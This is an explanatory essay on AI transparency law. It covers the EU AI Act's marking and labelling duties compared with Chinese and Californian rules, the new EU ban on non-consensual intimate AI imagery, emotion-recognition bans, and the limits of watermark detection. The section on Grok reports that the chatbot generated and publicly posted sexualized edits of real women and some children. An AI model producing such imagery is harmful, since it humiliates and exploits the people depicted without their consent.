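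On 10 June 2026, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how to mark and label AI-generated content. Independent experts drew it up (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the code generally requires providers to combine several layers of machine-readable marking, and deployers to label deepfakes and certain texts. Although the code is voluntary, companies that do not comply with the marking duty itself risk the same maximum fine as providers of general-purpose models.

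### Labelling rules in China and California

China's labelling measures for AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025 and cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. They use explicit labels that people can see or hear, such as captions or spoken notices, and implicit labels stored in the file's metadata. Platforms must check uploaded files for implicit labels and, if they find one, tell viewers that the content is AI-generated. If they find none, but the user declares the content to be AI-generated or the platform detects other traces of AI, they tell viewers that it may be AI-generated.

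California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, covers images, video and audio but not text. It applies only to providers whose generative AI systems have more than one million monthly visitors or users. These providers must embed a hidden disclosure in their output, let users add a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. The legislature passed the law in 2024 and later moved its start date to 2 August 2026.

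| | EU, Article 50 | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modalities | Audio, images, video, text | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes | Images, video, audio |
| Minimum number of users | None | None | More than one million a month |
| Hidden mark | Required | Required | Required |
| Visible label | Deployers must disclose deepfakes and some text | Required for content that could mislead the public | Provider must offer it as an option |
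| Platforms that spread the content | Encouraged to preserve marks | Must check for marks | Large platforms have duties from 2027 |

California's user threshold exempts small companies, but a voice-cloning site with 50,000 users can still serve many fraudsters. EU and Chinese rules would cover that site. The threshold makes more sense for California's requirement to provide a detection tool, which is expensive to run and most useful for popular generators.

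### The ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

A fake nude photograph humiliates the person whose face it shows even if everyone knows it is fake, so labels do little to help them. The EU therefore added two prohibitions to Article 5 of the AI Act, its list of banned practices. Both apply from 2 December 2026.

One ban covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, videos, audio "or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person engaged in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other covers child sexual abuse material and has no exception for consent, though it allows for defences under national law, such as a police investigation. According to the European Union, "realistic" refers to the person's face, voice or body, even if the setting is absurd. The ban on non-consensual imagery does not cover cartoonish depictions,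 or edits to an existing intimate picture that neither expose more of the body nor change the sexual activity shown.

A provider breaks the law if it sells a system intended for such material. It also breaks the law if all of the following are true:

- The system's design or capabilities make such material a reasonably foreseeable result.
- Users can reproduce that result without significant technical changes.
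- The provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

Suitable safeguards include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on complaints. If a user finds a prompt that gets past the filter of a well-protected image editor, the provider has not necessarily broken the law, but it has to respond. Failing to fix the problem after several reports would be much harder to defend.

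Safeguards help determine whether a provider breaks the ban, whereas the Commission disregards them when it classifies a model as posing systemic risk. If two companies offer the same image model and only one has adequate safeguards, the other breaks the law. The regulation still allows providers to develop the underlying technical ability.

A deployer breaks the law only if it uses a system in order to make the prohibited material. Because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use, someone who makes a fake nude of a former partner at home is probably not covered. The Act can still apply to the company that supplied the tool, and it leaves in force other laws, including criminal law, that may apply to the user. Companies that breach Article 5 face the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

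### The part played by Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photos other people had posted. Grok generated and publicly posted pictures of women, and in some cases children, in bikinis or underwear. In January 2026, xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers and then announced that it would block such edits of real people. The European Commission opened an investigation of X under the Digital Services Act the same month.

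The amendments soon followed. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* notes that the Commission's proposal of November 2025 contained no such ban. The Council, which represents the member states, added one to its negotiating position in March 2026, and the European Parliament included an equivalent. The regulation refers to the spread of "nudification" apps, which exist to undress people in photographs, and to the widespread use of AI systems that make intimate or abusive material. It does not name Grok. The timing suggests that the Grok case made lawmakers act faster, but it was not their only reason.

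The European Union's ban would also not cover many of the pictures that caused the outcry. For adults, it covers only depictions that reveal intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity, and it expressly excludes partial nudity that does neither. A realistic picture of a woman in a bikini would usually not be covered, even if she never agreed to the edit, though data protection law or her right to her own image might still protect her.

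The digital rights network EDRi argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the prohibitions and used the wrong process, because Article 112 of the AI Act already provided for reviewing the list of banned practices. Ireland had supported the ban but asked for careful drafting to avoid unintended consequences, according to a Council of the European Union working paper (2026). The final wording addresses part of that concern by tying a general-purpose provider's liability to its safeguards. However, it doesn't specify how many failures make those safeguards inadequate, so providers will have to find out in practice.

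### Emotion recognition and biometric categorisation

The AI Act's main rules on what a system reads concern biometric data, which comes from people's physical or behavioural characteristics, such as their faces and voices. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans systems that categorise people by using biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

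Outside these bans, both practices can be lawful. A shop could use cameras to estimate whether customers look pleased, but Article 50(3) requires it to inform them by the time they are first exposed to the system. The Act also treats emotion recognition as a high-risk use, which brings further duties from 2 December 2027. Stephenson Harwood points out that telling people about a system does not make its use lawful, so an employer cannot avoid the workplace ban by notifying staff.

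A general model that processes speech may detect a trembling voice even if nobody designed it to assess emotions. Whether this triggers the rules depends on the definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An emotion recognition system is an AI system "for the purpose of" identifying or inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. The intended purpose is the one the provider states in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A general voice assistant is therefore not an emotion recognition system just because it could tell that a speaker is upset.

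However, the workplace ban also covers use. According to the European Commission's summary, it applies to placing a system on the market, putting it into service specifically to infer emotions, or using it to do so. A manager who asks a general assistant to rate how anxious an employee sounds can break the law even if the developer never intended that use.

The Act's rules differ in how much a system's abilities matter. The marking duty applies to any system that can generate the listed content, whatever its purpose. The ban on intimate imagery covers a system that can generate such imagery if the provider has not put proper safeguards in place. The ability to recognize emotions is not enough on its own to trigger the rules on emotion recognition.

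Relying on purpose makes sense here because a test based on the ability to hear emotion would keep employers from using almost any voice assistant, even for taking notes. But the purpose test lets a developer sell an assistant that readily rates people's moods, as long as the developer advertises it for something else and forbids such ratings in its terms. Lawmakers could close this gap by borrowing the test from the ban on intimate imagery and requiring safeguards against foreseeable misuse. OpenAI has already trained GPT-4o to refuse or hedge on some questions about a speaker's voice. However, a model often can't tell whether a speaker is at work, so a strict safeguard might also block harmless or helpful uses elsewhere.

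### A voice assistant from design to job interview

Suppose a company builds a voice assistant on its own general model and sells it to employers for scheduling meetings and answering staff questions. As the provider, it must design the assistant so that people learn they are talking to AI no later than the first interaction. The notice must be accessible to people with disabilities. The provider must also mark the synthetic speech and text, although the Commission's guidelines make special allowance for short-lived content in real-time sessions.

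If the company had bought the model from another developer, that developer would have no duties under Article 50, though the European Commission encourages model providers to build in marking. The assistant's provider can rely on marks the model adds, but it remains responsible for making sure they comply.

The provider's marketing also matters. A provider that advertises the assistant as a way to track how staff feel is selling an emotion recognition system for a banned use, while one that advertises the same model only for managing calendars is not. A feature that makes the assistant speak more gently to people who sound upset is harder to classify, because the provider designed it to react to emotion even if the assistant never reports that emotion to anyone.

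An employer then buys the assistant and becomes a deployer. If the employer uses it for ordinary scheduling, it has few duties beyond supporting its staff's AI literacy. If the employer uses the assistant with a clone of the chief executive's voice to record messages that sound authentic, it must disclose that the recordings are artificial. If the employer retrains the assistant and puts it into service under its own name, it becomes the provider of a new system and takes on the duties to inform people and mark the output.

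Next, the employer has the assistant interview job applicants and score their answers. The Act lists the evaluation of job candidates as a high-risk use, whatever the modality. By changing the assistant's intended purpose, the employer becomes the provider of a high-risk system. From 2 December 2027, it has duties on risk management, data quality and human oversight. Applicants must then be told that they are talking to AI and that a high-risk system is helping to assess them.

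Under the 2026 amendments, the original company stops being the provider of that system but must cooperate with the employer by handing over the necessary documentation, explaining known weaknesses and giving technical access for testing. It can avoid these duties by clearly specifying in advance that customers may not turn the assistant into a high-risk system. Many developers of general assistants will have an incentive to include such a clause, which would leave the employer responsible for a system it may not understand.

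Finally, the employer asks the assistant to judge from applicants' voices whether they are nervous or enthusiastic. The Commission's separate guidelines on prohibited practices include recruitment in the ban on emotion recognition in the workplace, so this use is already illegal, even if the applicant consents. Asking the assistant to guess an applicant's race from their voice would fall under the ban on biometric categorisation.

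If the employer first transcribes the interview and asks the assistant to look for enthusiasm in the text, the Commission considers this outside the emotion ban because it does not treat written words as biometric data. The scoring is still a high-risk use. An applicant could be rejected because of the same inference, whether it came from their voice or the transcript. The distinction may be justified if voices reveal things people cannot control while words are easier to choose, but it gives employers an easy way around the ban.

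### Gaps in detection and responsibility

Rules based on content and use can cover harms that take little compute to cause, but labelling works only if the marks stay with the content and someone in the distribution chain has a duty to show them.

Suppose a share *a* of the pictures on a website is AI-generated, providers mark a share *c* of those, and a share *s* of the marks survives cropping, compression and reposting. If no real photograph carries a mark, the chance that an unmarked picture is AI-generated is

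*a*(1 − *cs*) / (1 − *acs*).

Consider a hypothetical set of pictures in which 30% are AI-generated, providers mark 70% of those, and 80% of the marks survive. An unmarked picture then has about a 16% chance of being AI-generated. If only 30% of the marks survive, the chance rises to about 25%, close to the 30% for any picture in the set, so viewers learn little from a missing mark. In general, a mark can be good evidence that a picture is artificial, but its absence cannot prove that a picture is real. Open models make this worse because people who run their own copies can remove the marking software.

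A deepfake can also reach an audience without Article 50 requiring anyone to label it. If a hobbyist makes a fake clip of a politician and posts it for fun, the provider of the video generator must mark it, but the hobbyist is not a deployer and does not have to label it. A platform that only hosts the clip has no duty under Article 50. Other laws may require the platform to act, and China's rules close much of this gap by making platforms check for marks.

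Content rules are also a poor guide to how capable a system is. Article 50 requires a developer that adds image output to a text chatbot to mark the pictures from the first day, even if they are crude. Adding image input triggers no new marking duty under that article, although it may matter more for severe risks.
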